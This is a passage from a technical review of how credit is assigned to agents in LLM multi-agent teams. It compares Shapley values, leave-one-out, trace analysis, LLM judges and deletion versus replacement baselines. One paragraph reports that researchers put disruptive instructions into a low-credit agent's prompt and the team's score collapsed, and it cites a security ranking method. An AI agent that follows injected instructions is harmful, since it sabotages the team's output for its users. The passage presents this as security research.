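The two methods agreed poorly on WorkBench, where two agents share a role, with more than one model. When Lu and colleagues rebuilt the teams with agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rank correlations were again low in the two structures without an orchestrator, at 0.36 and 0.10.

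### What a trace can support

A trace can show which points would lose their support if we crossed out an agent's statements and nobody wrote anything new. This is close to deleting the agent from a team whose other members never react. Jiang and colleagues prove that their scores equal the ordinary Shapley values under conditions that rule out such reactions: the result depends only on who is present and not on the order, the record contains everything relevant, and no message overrides another.

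One of their medical examples shows what the trace leaves out. Agent A extracts the symptoms and other details of a 72-year-old patient from a medical record. B uses them to diagnose a heart attack and halve the dose of a blood thinner, because the patient weighs only 50 kg. C makes the same diagnosis directly from the record. D writes the prescription from the diagnosis and the dose. The diagnosis is worth 10 points and the prescription 20.

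According to the trace, the diagnosis needs either C or both A and B, while the prescription needs A, B and D. The Shapley values are 8.33 each for A and B, and 6.67 each for C and D. The coalition of C and D is worth 10, because neither agent worked out the dose. If C and D actually worked alone, D might notice the patient's weight and reduce the dose itself, which would earn all 30 points, or it might prescribe the full dose and endanger the patient. The record contains neither event, so no analysis of it can determine which would happen.

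The method also scores only what the answer contains. If one agent misleads the others and the team misses a point, the calculation leaves out that point and the agent is not penalized. A rubric can penalize errors, but only those its writer thought to list.

The tracing works fairly well on its own terms. Jiang and colleagues checked 160 of the links their model had found between statements. For each link, they removed the supporting statements from an agent's input and re-ran that agent three times. The later statement appeared in 96% of the original runs but in only 2% of the runs without its support. Rewording the input without removing the support made no difference. By their criteria, 149 of the 160 links passed. The test does not show how many links the model missed, and they do not claim that a run has one true set of links. When they had other models do the tracing, some found almost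 entirely different links, yet the agent rankings correlated at 0.82 to 0.96 with the original ones.

On 50 medical questions, the tracing scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with exact Shapley values, compared with 0.58 for leave-one-out and 0.48 for a language model that divided the credit directly. Tracing took about 14 model calls per question, while the exact calculation took 96. Three agents worked separately before another step combined their answers, so no agent could react to another's absence. These are good results, but the team was built to meet the conditions under which tracing and the exact calculation should agree.

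Agreement was less consistent in four workflows whose agents depended on one another. The average rank correlation with re-runs in which one agent was absent was again 0.81, but each workflow included an agent that only passed text along. Both methods ranked this agent at or near the bottom, which makes agreement easier. In the medical workflow, the shares of credit were far apart:

| Agent's job | Share from the trace | Share from re-runs without the agent |
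|---|---|---|
| Case facts | 39% | 15% |
| Risk assessment | 38% | 5% |
| Next steps and safety limits | 22% | 78% |

Jiang and colleagues argue that re-runs underrate agents whose work the others can reconstruct. That probably explains the risk assessor's 5%. But if the others can reconstruct the assessment, 5% is closer to what the team would lose by dropping the agent, and 38% is closer to the share of the work the agent did.

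An agent that gets a low score from a trace can still do harm. In one workflow, specialists did the analysis and a final agent only merged and formatted their results. The final agent got almost no credit, yet the team's score collapsed when Jiang and colleagues put disruptive instructions into that agent's prompt. For security, ranking agents by how strongly they affect the output is more useful. *CAIR* (Giloni, Picardi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a counterfactual analysis that can also run while the team is working, and was tested on 30 use cases. Such a ranking has a different meaning from a Shapley value, since an agent that ruins every answer would rank high.

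### Asking the agents to ignore a colleague

A language model can also estimate the result of a re-run without performing it. *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection* (Cui, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduced this kind of simulated removal for debates, in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. After the debate, the method instructs each remaining agent to rethink the question while disregarding one named agent's answer. The change in the team's majority answer approximates the leave-one-out score.

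The saving comes from skipping the new debate. With N agents, T rounds, a question of Q tokens and answers of R tokens, a debate without one agent takes

(N − 1) × [Q + R(N − 2)(T − 1) + RT]

tokens. The extra round takes (N − 1)(C + R), where C is the length of the instruction. For five agents and three rounds, with invented lengths of 200 tokens for the question, 300 for an answer and 50 for the instruction, the new debate takes 11,600 tokens and the extra round 1,400. Both formulas count only new text. The actual saving is smaller if the provider charges again for the earlier conversation, which every agent needs in order to rethink its answer.

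Cui and colleagues ran debates among three to five agents on school math, multiple-choice questions and short biographies. Most of the agents used GPT-3.5, and the rest used Baichuan2-7B, a weaker model. They compared the extra round with real debates with one agent left out. In 14 of the 18 comparisons that varied team size, the two methods moved the team's accuracy in the same direction. Their estimates differed by an average of 2.8 percentage points. Leaving out the agent changed accuracy by only 4.6 points on average, so the average error was more than half the size of the effect.

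In one case, leaving a GPT-3.5 agent out of a three-agent math debate lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 75.7%, while the extra round raised it to 81.1%. As evidence of consistency, Cui and colleagues also note that the differences between the methods lie within "limits of agreement". These limits are calculated from those same differences, as their average plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, so about 95% of the differences would normally lie within them however badly the methods disagreed.

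A deeper problem with the method is that an instruction to disregard an agent does not remove influence that has already spread to the others. If Alice's argument persuades Bob in the second round, Bob's final answer contains her reasoning, and the other agents may go on using it because they read it there. In a real debate without Alice, Bob might never have thought of her argument.

### Checking judges against real runs

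Lu and colleagues tested a different version, in which an outside language model acts as a judge and estimates how the team would do without certain agents. They ran every non-empty coalition under deletion and compared the results with the estimates of four judges. On PlanCraft, a benchmark of Minecraft crafting tasks, the judges were wrong in 30–52% of individual cases. In most of these errors, they predicted success but the reduced team failed.

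The table gives the range across the four judges for some of the teams. R² measures how close the estimates are to the real coalition values. It is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for estimates as accurate as giving every coalition the real average, and negative for less accurate ones. LiveCodeBench is a benchmark of competitive programming problems.

| Benchmark and team structure | R² | Rank correlation |
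|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft, centralized | −39.48 to −11.93 | 0.67 to 0.80 |
| PlanCraft, decentralized | −10.21 to 0.78 | 0.52 to 0.72 |
| WorkBench, independent | −5.84 to −2.54 | 0.92 to 0.93 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, independent | −2,551 to −1,532 | −0.77 to −0.72 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, centralized | −1.20 to 0.69 | 0.36 to 0.92 |
| LiveCodeBench, independent | 0.79 to 0.96 | 0.76 to 0.87 |

The enormous negative R² values for BrowseComp-Plus overstate how wrong the judges were. Even the full independent team answered only 4% of the research questions, so the real values of all the coalitions were nearly the same. R² is 1 minus the squared errors divided by the spread of the real values, so it can become hugely negative when that spread is tiny. The judges were still badly wrong, since they estimated success rates of 20–50%.

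The judges do better in some teams when measured by rank correlation. When Lu and colleagues repeated the real PlanCraft runs, the new coalition values had rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with the old ones. The judges' correlations for centralized PlanCraft teams were not far below that, at 0.67 to 0.80. The judges ranked those coalitions fairly well but greatly overestimated their performance.

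The harm to the Shapley values depends on the pattern of the errors. If a judge overestimates every non-empty coalition of six agents by 0.4 and the empty team keeps its value of zero, each agent's score rises by 0.4/6, or about 0.07, and the ranking stays the same. Uneven errors do more damage. On LiveCodeBench, for example, every coalition without the coder actually scores zero. The judges gave those coalitions between 0 and 0.10 in the independent teams, but much higher values when the agents could communicate, perhaps because they predicted that another agent would take over the coding. These higher values shift credit from the coder to agents that cannot write the program.

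GPT-5.4, a more capable judge, was further from the real values than the smaller GPT-5-mini in all four PlanCraft team structures. Lu and colleagues also gave GPT-5-mini a detailed rubric, had it criticize and revise its estimates, and took a majority vote over three judgments. None of these changes consistently improved agreement with the real runs, and the vote tripled the cost.

The errors also affected decisions. In 16 combinations of benchmark and team structure, Lu and colleagues removed the agent that each method rated as most harmful. The success rate stayed the same or improved in 12 of the 16 when they chose the agent by real deletion, but fell in 11 when they chose it by the judge's estimates.

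The remaining argument for judges is price. These are the average costs per team structure:

| Benchmark | Judge, all coalitions | Deletion, all coalitions | Deletion, leave-one-out only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft | $6.70 | $264.47 | $57.18 |
| WorkBench | $3.70 | $41.20 | $11.34 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | $5.49 | $1,417.20 | $512.70 |
| LiveCodeBench | $5.80 | $436.97 | $168.95 |

On WorkBench, a developer who can spend $11 instead of $4 gets real leave-one-out results, although the duplicated agents there cause separate problems for leave-one-out. On BrowseComp-Plus, the same step costs over $500 more, so a judge may be worth trying first if the developer also runs a few coalitions for real. The most informative coalitions to run are those missing an agent with a unique tool or permission, because a judge that predicts another agent will step in will overestimate these coalitions most.

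## Is any baseline neutral?

Even a judge that predicted every re-run perfectly would need to be told which re-run to predict, such as one with the agent deleted or one with a weaker model in its place. A neutral baseline would settle this, because it would be a form of absence that everyone had to accept, whatever they wanted the scores for. The Shapley axioms don't supply one, and a few short proofs show how much they leave open.

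### What the axioms leave open

The axioms determine the scores only once the coalition values are given, and those values depend on the baseline. Let v_b(S) be the value of coalition S under baseline b. Another baseline, c, gives different values, v_c(S), and the scores computed from either set satisfy the axioms. The axioms therefore give no reason to choose b over c.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, raised this objection to using Shapley values to explain machine-learning models. They wrote that researchers had applied the formula to the same kind of prediction in many ways, with very different results, which made its uniqueness "meaningless". Their own method, Baseline Shapley, replaces each absent input with its value in a fixed baseline input. They prove that no other method satisfies a slightly different list of axioms, but the theorem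 takes the baseline as given. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, likewise conclude that an agent's contributions to a team are unique for a given v, but that the choice of v is a modelling decision.

The choice of baseline determines which behaviour scores zero. If agent i and its baseline give the same outputs for the same inputs, with the same probabilities, the team is the same system whether the agent is present or absent. So v_b(S ∪ {i}) = v_b(S) for every coalition S, and the null player axiom gives the agent a score of zero.

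Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, show that credit depends on the baseline when the players are single actions. In the game DoorKey, a program has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. They scored the same perfect run of 13 actions against two baselines. Compared with random actions, nearly every step got the same credit. The second baseline was a navigator that takes the shortest path to the goal and ignores walls. The steps after the door then got almost no credit, because the navigator already does the right thing once the door is open.

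**The total to be shared also depends on the baseline**, because the scores add up to v(N) − v_b(∅). In the invented team of a planner, a coder and a reviewer, the total was 0.80 when absent agents were deleted and 0.40 when weaker models replaced them.

The total can even be negative. Lu and colleagues also use an improved prompt as an agent's reference state and measure what the team gains from the improvement. If we score the current agent against that improved version, the gain becomes a loss. An agent could be worth +20 points compared with nothing and −5 compared with itself with a better prompt.

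A baseline would do little harm if it only raised or lowered all the scores together. **But separate baselines for each agent can produce any ranking**, even in the simplest kind of team, where contributions just add up. Suppose agent i adds qᵢ points when present and its baseline adds rᵢ points when it is absent:

v_b(S) = (sum of qᵢ for agents in S) + (sum of rᵢ for agents not in S)

Agent i then changes the result by qᵢ − rᵢ whenever it joins, so its Shapley value is φᵢ = qᵢ − rᵢ. Anyone who wants agent i to score tᵢ can choose a baseline with rᵢ = qᵢ − tᵢ. In this invented example, the second set of baselines reverses the ranking:

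| Agent | Points it adds | Score if every baseline adds 5 | Score if the baselines add 28, 15 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 25 | 2 |
| B | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 10 |

In practice, the available substitutes limit the choice of baseline, because nobody can find a stand-in of exactly the desired quality for every role.

Teams seldom work this simply. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that a single number per agent can account for the value of every group only if the agents never interact. **If they do interact, one agent's baseline can change another agent's score**, as happened with the coin-tossing reviewer. With two agents, the first one's Shapley value is

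φ₁ = ½ [v(1) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(1, 2) − v(2)]

In a team of two, an agent's Shapley value is the average of what it adds when its teammate is present and what it adds when a baseline replaces the teammate. The value therefore depends on the teammate's baseline as well as the agent's own. Suppose a planner's plans add 20 points when the real coder reads them. If the coder's stand-in can't program, the plans add nothing, and the planner scores 10, the average of 20 and 0. If the stand-in is a weaker model that gains 10 points from the plans, the planner scores 15. The planner and its own baseline are the same in both cases, so a neutral baseline for the planner would not be enough without one for the coder.

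These proofs show that any case for a particular baseline must rest on something other than the axioms. They don't imply that all baselines are equally sensible.

### Candidates for a natural zero

**An empty message** looks like the obvious zero because it contains no information. It is also easy to reproduce and treats every agent alike. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen et al.) points out that replacing a message with a blank changes nothing downstream if no later agent reads it. If later agents do read it, they may react to the blank itself.

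Silence can also be an agent's real output. Suppose a reviewer writes only when it finds a mistake. Whenever it correctly stays silent, its output matches its baseline, so it gets no credit, although a worse reviewer might have demanded a harmful change. The same problem occurs with input features. In their survey of Shapley algorithms, Chen and colleagues describe a model that uses a person's height, weight and gender. With zero as the baseline, the same man's gender gets a score of 0 from the same model if the data code men as 0, and −10 if they code men as 1.

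**Using one common substitute for every agent** prevents a researcher from choosing a convenient baseline for each role. But a model may code well and review poorly, so the same substitute can set a higher standard for the coder than for the reviewer. In another invented team with additive contributions, the coder adds 50 points and the reviewer adds 30. Model X would add 40 points as the coder and 5 as the reviewer, while model Y would add 20 in either role.

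| Baseline | Coder's score | Reviewer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 10 | 25 |
| Model Y | 30 | 10 |
| X half the time, Y half the time | 20 | 17.5 |
| X 60% of the time, Y 40% | 18 | 19 |

The reviewer ranks first when model X is the default, and the coder ranks first when model Y is. When Yang and colleagues changed their default model, they checked how models ranked within each role, so their check doesn't rule out this kind of reversal between roles.

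Averaging over many baselines means no single substitute decides the result. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest it when no baseline is more compelling than the others. The Shapley formula is linear in v, so averaging the scores from many baselines gives the same result as averaging the coalition values first. But someone has to choose the weights, and in the table, raising model X's weight from 50% to 60% is enough to put the reviewer ahead of the coder.

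The researcher also has to decide whether to draw the stand-ins together or separately. In an example adapted from Sundararajan and Najmi, a team of two agents succeeds only if both do their jobs, and each stand-in does its job half the time. If the stand-ins always work or fail together, perhaps because they use the same online service, the empty team succeeds 50% of the time. If they fail independently, it succeeds 25% of the time. If the real team always succeeds, the total credit is 0.50 in the first case and 0.75 in the second, although each stand-in is equally reliable in both.

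**The agent's own usual behaviour** has a better claim to be neutral, because the researcher brings in nothing from outside the team. Li, Lee and Bareinboim use it throughout training. Ben-Gal and Tong call it "retention". They keep the outputs that the agents in a coalition gave and average over what the other agents might have written. This baseline works for every system, including chains that would stop if an agent were deleted.

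Retention also has a mathematical advantage in training. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that any retention score pushes an agent in the same direction, on average, as rewarding it with the team's result. For removal, Ben-Gal and Tong can guarantee this only with the leave-one-out score. That still leaves two valid baselines, and the choice between them depends on which signal is less noisy. In their training runs with nine agents on school mathematics problems, a removal score led to faster learning than the team's shared reward.

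Measuring an agent against its own usual behaviour has the same drawback as resampling, because that behaviour then scores zero. Ben-Gal and Tong describe a router that returns agent 1's answer 80% of the time and agent 2's 20% of the time. If agent 1 is always right and agent 2 is always wrong, removing agent 1 lowers the success rate from 80% to zero, so agent 1's removal score is 0.80. Its retention score is zero, because another answer from agent 1 would have been just as good.

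A decision threshold gives neutrality a more precise meaning. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani and colleagues, 2020) defines neutrality by the decision a person makes using a model's prediction. If a bank rejects applicants whose predicted risk of default is above 50%, a prediction of exactly 50% favours neither decision. The baseline is an input that produces this prediction. The scores then explain why an applicant falls on one side of the threshold.

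Usually, infinitely many inputs produce the same prediction. Izzo and colleagues narrow them down by setting every feature to the same percentile of its values in the data, or to the opposite percentile if the feature lowers the prediction. For a network with a single layer, raising the percentile from 0 to 100 moves the prediction continuously from its lowest value to its highest, so it must reach the threshold at some percentile. For deeper networks, they search layer by layer, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

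The method was tested on synthetic data and on credit card defaults. Only the threshold baseline made the model's confidence fall steadily to zero as features were replaced. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because confidence was measured as distance from 50% and the baseline was chosen to produce 50%. In a separate test, the features that each method ranked highest were replaced and the model was retrained. Averaging over real data did best on the synthetic data, and the threshold baseline did best on the credit card data.

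For an agent team, the threshold might be the success rate a client requires. If the client requires 70% and the team of coder and reviewer reaches 80%, the agents share 10 points. The threshold doesn't determine how they divide those points. If the stand-in coder adds 45 points and the stand-in reviewer adds 25, each agent scores 5. If the stand-ins add 50 and 20, the reviewer gets all 10 points, and if they add 40 and 30, the coder does. Setting both stand-ins to the same percentile would require someone to choose a population of possible coders and reviewers to rank.

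### The older debate about input features

Researchers who explain machine-learning models have kept looking for a correct baseline. In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021), Ren, Zhou and colleagues objected that nobody had checked whether baseline values represent absence. They defined an optimal baseline value in causal terms and proposed a way to learn it. *FRInGe* (2026) defines the reference point by the model's predictions instead of its inputs. This avoids choosing a blank image or a row of zeros, but the explanation then depends on the choice of reference prediction.

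Xiaolei Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, gives an example of an ordinary replacement that isn't neutral. A model rated the film review "plot is fun but vague" as negative with a probability of 0.71, and replacing "plot" with "script" raised this to 0.82. Lu proposes using replacements that, taken alone, leave the probabilities of the possible answers unchanged. Lu acknowledges that this condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a word that is uninformative alone may still matter in combination with others. Stand-in agents have the same problem whenever other agents react to what they write.

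Other researchers argue that the baseline is part of the question. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites social science findings that people explain events by answering "Why P rather than Q?" According to *The Explanation Game* (2019), the person who wants the explanation should choose Q deliberately. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a person refused a loan. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age gets no credit or blame, and the explanation covers only things the applicant can change.

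Recent work mostly supports this second view. Sarpong and Commey (2026) surveyed 105 works for *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They conclude that "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and propose a checklist for reporting assumptions. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) compares explanations of one network under two baselines and says "Neither picture is wrong". It warns that a variable may look important simply because its value is far from the baseline.

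Experiments haven't settled the matter, partly because the usual tests need a baseline of their own. A deletion test removes the inputs that a method ranks highest and measures how quickly the model's output changes. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that which method does best on such tests depends heavily on what replaces the removed inputs. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value that define absence differently, and none was best on every measure. In 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, no version made decisions more accurate, although the explanations made people more confident.

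The proofs about agents apply equally to input features, since they use only coalition values. Averaging is easier to defend for features, though, because a model usually comes with a data set that shows which values occur and how often, while no comparable data set lists the agents that might have filled a role.

The other difference is that agents are easier to remove than model inputs. A developer can delete an agent and run the rest of the team, but most models need a value for every input, so a removed input must be replaced with a substitute. That substitute may not describe anything real. Chen and colleagues point out in their survey that an average over men and women gives a gender that no person in the data has.

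With some models, researchers can actually remove inputs. A vision transformer, a type of image model, processes a picture as a set of small patches, so a researcher can drop some of them, as *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) describes. In examples from *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), such models still recognized pictures with patches dropped, while a conventional image network, which had to process the masked regions as part of the picture, misclassified the same pictures. But a dropped patch still leaves a trace, because the remaining patches keep their original position labels. Likewise, deleting an agent leaves a trace if other agents' prompts still mention it.

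### An agent the team can do without

Deletion comes closest to neutrality when an agent is optional. Suppose a company sells a programming assistant with or without a security reviewer, and has written and tested separate prompts for each version. No other agent waits for the reviewer or depends on its tools, and the version without it has its own budget. The company has already decided what the reviewer's absence means, so the reviewer's leave-one-out score is the difference in performance between two products that customers already use.

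The separate prompts matter. Without them, the score would include any harm from leaving the other agents with instructions written for a different team.

When agents answer separately and a router chooses among their answers, every agent can be optional. Ben-Gal and Tong use such a router as an example of a system where removal is well defined, because it chooses among whatever answers remain. If the router also skips empty answers, deleting an agent gives the same result as replacing it with a silent stand-in. Every coalition with at least one agent can run, so the researcher has to invent a value only for the empty pool. That value can't change the ranking, because it shifts all the Shapley values equally.

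The security reviewer's Shapley value is less well founded than its leave-one-out score, because it also depends on coalitions without the coder, which the company never designed or sold. Keeping the coder in every coalition avoids this problem, but "no reviewer" is still the right baseline only for a customer who might go without one. A customer who must have a security review by law needs to know how much better this reviewer is than a cheaper one, and comparing the two products on sale doesn't show that.

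## How much do scores and rankings change with the baseline?

An agent's score can differ greatly depending on whether the baseline deletes the agent or gives it a different model. A customer who could do without a security reviewer needs the score from deletion, but that score may mislead a customer who only wants a cheaper reviewer. In *Agents That Matter*, Lu and colleagues ran every coalition of the same teams under both baselines.

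### A reference state for each agent

The framework gives each agent i a reference state bᵢ, which is what the researcher switches the agent to. Under deletion, bᵢ is nothing. Under replacement, it is the same role, prompt and tools with another model. If S is the set of agents in their reference states and v_b(S) is the team's average result, agent i's score is

φᵢ = Σ w(S) × [v_b(S ∪ {i}) − v_b(S)]

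where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and w(S) is the weight of that set. A score therefore depends on three choices: the reference states, the weights, and the metric that turns a run into a number.

Lu and colleagues compare four sets of weights. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the empty set, so agent i is the only one that changes. The Shapley value uses its usual weights. The Owen value sorts the agents into groups and counts only the orders in which each group arrives together. The Myerson value uses the communication links between agents, and if the agents present fall into unconnected pieces, their coalition's value is the sum of the pieces' separate values.

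The signs are reversed from the usual ones because S contains the agents that have changed, not those present. A deletion score of −0.20 means that success falls by 20 percentage points without the agent, so a negative score means that the agent helps. The sizes stay the same because reversing any order in which agents join the team gives an order in which they leave it. In the invented team of a planner, a coder and a reviewer, the Shapley values under pass-through would be −0.05, −0.65 and −0.10.

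In the main experiments, every agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The substitute was GPT-OSS-120B, the strongest open-weight model OpenAI had released. Teams had five workers on PlanCraft and WorkBench and four on BrowseComp-Plus and LiveCodeBench, and the centralized and hybrid teams also had an orchestrator. Lu and colleagues computed the scores from 100 tasks per benchmark, with three runs of each configuration, and kept 200 other tasks to test what happens when a developer acts on the scores.

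Replacing absent agents cost more than deleting them, even with a cheap substitute, because a coalition with replaced agents still runs a full team. Over the four wirings, running every coalition on PlanCraft cost $912 with replacement and $705 with deletion. On BrowseComp-Plus, it cost $6,717 with replacement and $4,165 with deletion.

### Deleting an agent or changing its model

The contrast is largest for the orchestrator. Deleting it led to losses of 16 to 34 points, while replacing its model led to changes of only −4 to +3 points. GPT-OSS-120B may do this job about as well as GPT-5.4 partly because the software limits the damage a weak orchestrator can do when planning. The orchestrator has to write its plan in a fixed format, and if the plan is malformed, the system gives each worker a generic subtask instead.

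The four benchmarks give 80 cases, counting each agent separately in each wiring. Deleting the agent lowered success in 91% of cases, and replacing it raised success in 46%. A developer who looked only at the deletion scores would conclude that nearly every agent was useful. With the replacement scores, the developer would also see that GPT-5.4 was the wrong choice for almost half of the jobs, although many of these gains are too small to distinguish from chance.

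The largest effect of deleting an agent is on LiveCodeBench, where removing the coder lowers the team's score by 62 to 64 points in two of the wirings. Part of this drop occurs because only the coder has permission to edit the program, which a substitute model in the same role would also have.

Changing the baseline can change every agent's rank even if only one agent moves relative to the others. In an earlier version of the paper, which used cheaper models and 50 tasks per benchmark, the orchestrator usually had the highest score under deletion and ranked at or near the bottom under replacement. On WorkBench, its score fell from 39 points under deletion to 6 under replacement in the centralized team, and from 36 to −4 in the hybrid team. If one of six agents drops from first place to last and the other five keep their order, the rank correlation between the two lists is only 0.14.

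MetaGPT, a team of agents organized like a software company, is a similar case. Its Product Manager writes the requirements that the other agents work from. A related paper, *Agent That Matters*, removed agents from MetaGPT and found that the Product Manager was a "dominant veto player", meaning that the team depended on having one. In the earlier version of their paper, Lu and colleagues instead changed the Product Manager's model from GPT-4o mini to Qwen3 Coder 30B, and success on short Python problems rose by 22 points. The two results are compatible because MetaGPT needs an agent to write the requirements, but GPT-4o mini was a poor choice for that role.

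Lu and colleagues then used the scores to choose which agent's model to change, and tested the changes on the 200 tasks they had kept aside. When they chose the agent with the most favourable replacement score, success stayed the same or improved in 15 of 16 combinations of benchmark and wiring, with gains of up to 9 points. When they chose by deletion score, it stayed the same or improved in 12 of 16. The scores came from the first 100 tasks, so luck on those tasks alone can't explain the results on the new ones.

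Small effects from replacing single agents can add up. Success fell by 18 to 22 points when every agent in the decentralized PlanCraft team or the hybrid LiveCodeBench team ran on GPT-OSS-120B. Both teams have five agents, so the average loss is about 4 points per agent. A single substitute may do no visible harm because the four remaining GPT-5.4 agents catch its mistakes, which they can no longer do once they are replaced too.

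### How concentrated the credit is

To compare whole sets of scores, Lu and colleagues measure how evenly each baseline spreads the credit. They turn the scores into shares by dropping the signs and dividing by the total, and then compute the normalized entropy

H = −(1 / log n) × Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is agent i's share and n is the number of agents. H is 1 if all the shares are equal and 0 if one agent has everything. These are the values for PlanCraft:

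| Baseline | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.724 | 0.713 | 0.580 | 0.599 |
| Replacement | 0.711 | 0.469 | 0.929 | 0.817 |

A team of six has an entropy of 0.58 if one agent holds 72% of the credit and the other five split the rest equally. If that agent holds 38% instead, the entropy is 0.93. So in the centralized team, deletion concentrates the credit heavily and replacement spreads it out. Lu and colleagues found that the concentrated credit goes to the orchestrator.

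Deletion does not always concentrate credit more than replacement does. The two baselines hardly differ in the independent team, where there is no orchestrator to delete and no agent waits for another. In the decentralized team, replacement concentrates credit more. Its value of 0.469 is what five agents would have if one of them held about 81% of the credit.

Entropy also ignores the size of the effects because it uses only shares, which is a problem for replacement. Six agents with scores of +0.01 or −0.01 have an entropy of exactly 1, and so do six agents worth 10 points each. The even spread in the centralized team could mean that the choice of model matters a little in every role, or that it matters in none and the shares are mostly noise.

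### Agents the team has twice and agents it cannot lose

Two features of a team decide how much the weights matter under deletion: whether it has duplicates and whether it has an indispensable agent.

WorkBench has duplicates. Three of its workers each cover one field (calendars, project management or website analytics), while the other two both handle customer records and email with the same tools. The earlier version of the paper used 50 WorkBench tasks, with eight from each of the five fields and ten that spanned several. Suppose that every worker solves everything in its own fields, and leave out the ten mixed tasks. The scores, in tasks solved and with the usual signs, would be as follows:

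| Agent | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 8 | 8 |
| Project management | 8 | 8 |
| Analytics | 8 | 8 |
| Customers and email, first agent | 0 | 8 |
| Customers and email, second agent | 0 | 8 |

Leave-one-out gives no credit for the 16 tasks that the duplicates solve. The Shapley value gives all five workers the same score, so small random differences would decide their order in a real experiment. Both effects help explain why the two methods rank WorkBench agents so differently in the wirings without an orchestrator. An orchestrator can reduce the problem by giving the duplicates different subtasks.

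An indispensable agent instead brings Shapley values and leave-one-out closer together. On LiveCodeBench, a planner can't add anything until the coder has joined. In a team of four, the coder joins before the planner in half of the orders, and in half of those the planner joins last. So in half of the orders where the planner can earn credit, its contribution is exactly what leave-one-out measures.

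Lu and colleagues also recalculated the scores with the essential agent always present. This changes the weights of the other agents. With the coder fixed in place, the planner joins last in only a third of the orders of the remaining three agents. Suppose that a plan adds 12 points for a coder working alone, 6 points if a tester or a reviewer is there too, and nothing if both are. The planner's ordinary Shapley value is

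φ = (1/12) × 12 + (2/12) × 6 + (3/12) × 0 = 2 points

With the coder always present, the planner scores 6 points, the average of 12, 6 and 0, but its leave-one-out score is zero. The recalculated score therefore reflects work that other agents can cover when the team is complete.

The correlations between leave-one-out and Shapley rankings fit this explanation. When absent agents are deleted, the correlations average 0.98 on LiveCodeBench, where the coder is indispensable, and 0.60 on WorkBench, where some agents are duplicates. When absent agents are replaced instead, the coder is no longer indispensable because its substitute can also write programs, and the LiveCodeBench average falls to 0.70.

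### Other teams and other substitutes

The contrast between deletion and replacement might have been peculiar to GPT-5.4, so Lu and colleagues repeated the experiments with three other team models:

| Benchmark | Team model | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | Llama-3.1-8B |
| WorkBench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Llama-3.1-8B |
| BrowseComp-Plus | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-30B |

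Deleting the orchestrator again did the most damage. Leave-one-out and Shapley rankings had an average correlation of 0.95 in the centralized and hybrid teams and 0.67 in the other two wirings. These averages cover both deletion and removals simulated by a judge.

Deleting a harmful agent helped these teams more than it helped the GPT-5.4 teams. Removing the agent with the most favourable deletion score raised success in 83% of the combinations of benchmark and wiring, by 6.4 points on average. The centralized team gained 14.7 points on WorkBench and the hybrid team gained 15.3, while no GPT-5.4 team gained more than about 8. Weaker models may interfere with one another more often. PlanCraft was the main exception, because removing any agent made its centralized and hybrid teams worse.

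The effect of replacing an agent depended on the substitute. On PlanCraft and WorkBench, teams with substitutes did better than teams with the same number of agents deleted. On BrowseComp-Plus, replacing an agent with Qwen3-30B was little better than deleting it.

Lu and colleagues also tried five substitutes for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite on PlanCraft, with between 3 and 32 billion parameters, and computed a new leave-one-out ranking for each. Replacing one agent changed average success by only a few points with any substitute that worked at all. With three agents replaced, the team with Llama-3.1-8B stayed close to its original success rate, while the teams with Qwen3 models fell 5 to 6 points below it. The Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters did about equally well, so a larger substitute was not necessarily stronger.

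The rankings also changed with the substitute, mostly among the low-ranked agents, so the lower half of the ranking is less reliable than the upper half. This test compares agents within one team, unlike the change of default model in CapaBench.

The smallest substitute, Llama-3.2-3B, took almost no useful actions, and replacing an agent with it had much the same effect as deleting the agent. Deletion and replacement therefore overlap somewhat as baselines. As the substitute gets worse, a replacement score depends more on how much the team needs the role and less on the difference between the two models.

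The choice of substitute also affects token use. Replacing three agents with one of the four working substitutes reduced token use by 39 to 48%. GPT-OSS-120B increased it in nearly all the GPT-5.4 teams, by 49 to 193% on PlanCraft and WorkBench when it ran every agent. Replacing an agent could therefore have little effect on the success rate but greatly increase token use.

### Does the baseline matter more than the weights?

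Lu and colleagues compare the two choices by deleting or replacing agents one at a time until they have changed the whole team. They start with the agent whose deletion or replacement looks most favourable and work down the ranking. The summary score is the average success rate over all steps, including the unchanged team. A good ranking puts the most valuable agents last, which keeps the average high.

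The weights make little difference by this measure. The four ranking methods differed by a median of 0.009, or less than one percentage point. But the results of Shapley rankings differed by 0.26 to 0.49 across interventions and wirings within a benchmark. In the teams with other models, the median difference between ranking methods was 0.008.

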